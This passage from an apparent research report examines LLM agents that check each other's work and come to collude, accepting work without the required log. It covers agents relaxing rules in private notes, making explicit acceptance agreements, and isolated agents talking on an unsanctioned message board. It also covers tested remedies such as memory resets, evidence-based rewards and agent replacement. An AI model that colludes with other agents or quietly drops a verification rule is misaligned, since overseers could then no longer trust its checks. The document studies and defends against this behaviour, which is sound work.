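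The methods also worked less well when nearly all the training examples had the same label, and when some questions had no objective answer. Combining several methods only partly helped. The ministry could face both problems, because it expects 80 percent of reforms to be good, and whether a reform did good is partly a question of values. Another open question is whether training for consistency can correct a model that starts out misaligned, according to *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute. The agenda adds that some such methods could themselves cause misalignment.

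### Agents that stop checking each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. In each round, each agent solves its own task, such as looking for a bug in code. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. But the messages can carry only about 1,000 characters, and most logs are 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so an agent that follows the rules must reject every time.

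The reward gives agents a reason to break this rule. A verdict earns 10 points if it is correct about the other agent's work, regardless of the evidence behind it. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate that agents using one model solve about 87 percent of their tasks correctly. Blindly accepting the work therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and blindly rejecting it earns 1.3.

Shi and colleagues count a round as collusive if both agents accept without the log. Collusion occurred at least once in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models, but never in the first round. Luo and colleagues used the published records for ten sequences of tasks and found that the share of collusive rounds ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82 percent of rounds.

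Agents usually arrived at this behaviour through private notes that they wrote after each round. When they received feedback that their rejections were wrong, they concluded that they should interpret the rule less strictly. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log.

The reward in this game depends on the truth, not agreement, but it still produces uninformative verdicts because accepting is usually right, just as High is usually right when 80 percent of reforms are good. If Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment used the truth in place of a peer's report, it would give agents no reason to follow the rule either, because always accepting and always rejecting would both earn 0 on average.

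*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that agents cannot satisfy. The collusion rates therefore show how readily agents drop an impractical rule and are weaker evidence that they would deceive anyone.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, trains agents to keep following the rule. If an agent has received the complete log, it gains one point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. If it hasn't, it gets zero for rejecting the work and loses one point for accepting it, even if the work was correct. This scoring makes following the rule the best choice, however reliable the other agent is.

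A larger penalty for accepting faulty work would be less dependable. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection loses 1 and a wrong acceptance loses $1+\lambda$. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, rejecting without the log pays more only if

$$\lambda>\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At 87 percent accuracy, $\lambda$ must exceed about 11, and at 99 percent it must exceed 196. More capable agents would therefore need much larger penalties.

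Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 192 runs of six rounds each. On ten new sequences of ten rounds each, the share of collusive rounds fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 percent. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. Without that reward, the same amount of training led to lower task success and more collusion.

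A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when its partner was untrained. It accepted work without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 69 percent for its partner. It had not simply learned to reject everything, because in a version of the game where the messages could carry the log, it accepted 92 percent of the time once the log had arrived, the same as before training. In that version, an automatic check counted 33 percent of its verdicts as accepting work without a complete log, down from 47.5 percent, but more than a third of those did follow a complete log, in a format the check didn't recognise.

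PROVE depends on this automatic check of whether the evidence arrived. The ministry could similarly check whether an evaluator had opened every file before giving a verdict. But no program can check whether the evaluator drew the right conclusion from the files, and Luo and colleagues say their method does not cover rules whose evidence requires judgment to assess.

### Agreements and learned habits

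*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which participants communicate and make an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which they adapt to one another's behaviour. Both occur in the checking game. Of the 45 colluding pairs that Cahyono studied, nine began with an explicit agreement. In one of the nine, an agent suggested that they accept each other's work if the conclusions seemed reasonable. In the other 36 pairs, an agent relaxed the rule privately.

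Training a model on majority answers does not require its copies to coordinate. The copies do not communicate, and each training step makes the answers that earned the reward more likely.

Proofs that honesty is an equilibrium assume that all the other evaluators stay honest, so they don't cover explicit collusion or coordination that training produces. This applies to the original peer-prediction method, the Bayesian truth serum, self-resolving markets and the theorem by Bergemann and colleagues. Colluding evaluators change their reports together. In training, evaluators may start far from honesty, and if they are copies of one model, each training step changes all of them at once.

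Under the many-task scoring methods of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues, no joint strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, even if the evaluators agree on it, as long as each report depends only on that evaluator's signal. These results don't cover evaluators who exchange messages or agree to report a shared cue. They also don't show that training will lead to the equilibrium with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues' proof for Peer Elicitation Games covers models as they learn, but it assumes that they stay close to honesty.

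### Attempts to break up collusion

Cahyono tested several remedies on pairs already colluding in Shi and colleagues' game. He saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted without the log in two rounds, then resumed it under different conditions. He used 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted without the log.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
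|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward ended, and agents knew | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward ended, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward ended, all memory deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continued, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continued, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

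**Restricted memory** has the strongest support. Collusion stopped in every pair when the reward ended and both agents lost all their memory. Shi and colleagues also found less collusion when they limited how much history the agents could see. But deleting only the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually wasn't enough. While the reward continued, new DeepSeek agents learned to collude within five rounds in all 15 runs. These results support giving each evaluator a new session for every file. A new session would not remove habits learned in training, such as one model's habit of answering 1 to every problem, because those are in the model's weights.

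**Random pairing** is harder to assess. Miller and colleagues proposed it for human raters, and Idowu and colleagues note that regulators rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the firms they oversee. Cahyono did not test random pairing in a large group. The closest test replaced one agent in a colluding pair. If the reward had ended, the newcomer never accepted without the log, so the pair stopped colluding, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion soon returned. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it returned more often than it arose between two new agents. Random pairing can break up an arrangement between two particular agents but not a habit that every evaluator shares.

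**Mixing models** slowed collusion in some combinations. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer based on a different model and kept the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. It returned least often when the pair was GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, in 13 of 30 runs. Collusion was more likely to return with a DeepSeek newcomer than with a newcomer based on the same model as the remaining agent. Which model is used therefore seems to matter more than whether the models differ.

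Penalties had a large effect only on GPT-6-Luna, and only when they came with a message explaining what it had done wrong. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer could get around penalties by changing a penalised model slightly and releasing it again with a clean record.

The best remedy was to let the agents send complete logs, which removed the cause of the collusion. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, agents that had previously colluded accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. However, all these results come from one game and from pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds.

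### Isolation and independence

Running evaluators in separate sessions prevents them from making explicit agreements only if they have no other way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The ministry would need to test whether its evaluators are isolated, for example by putting a distinctive false detail in one evaluator's files and checking whether it appears in another's assessment.

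Models may also coordinate without communicating. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family were more likely to settle on the same choice when they could not exchange messages. The UK AI Security Institute notes that AI systems may coordinate tacitly in different ways from people, which would make the coordination harder to detect. It also lists how to define independence between models as an open question.

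The ministry could check that its evaluators come from different developers, have separate memories and cannot exchange messages. These checks don't ensure that the evaluators' errors are independent given the true answer, as most of the theorems require. The Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared had different developers but made nearly identical mistakes.
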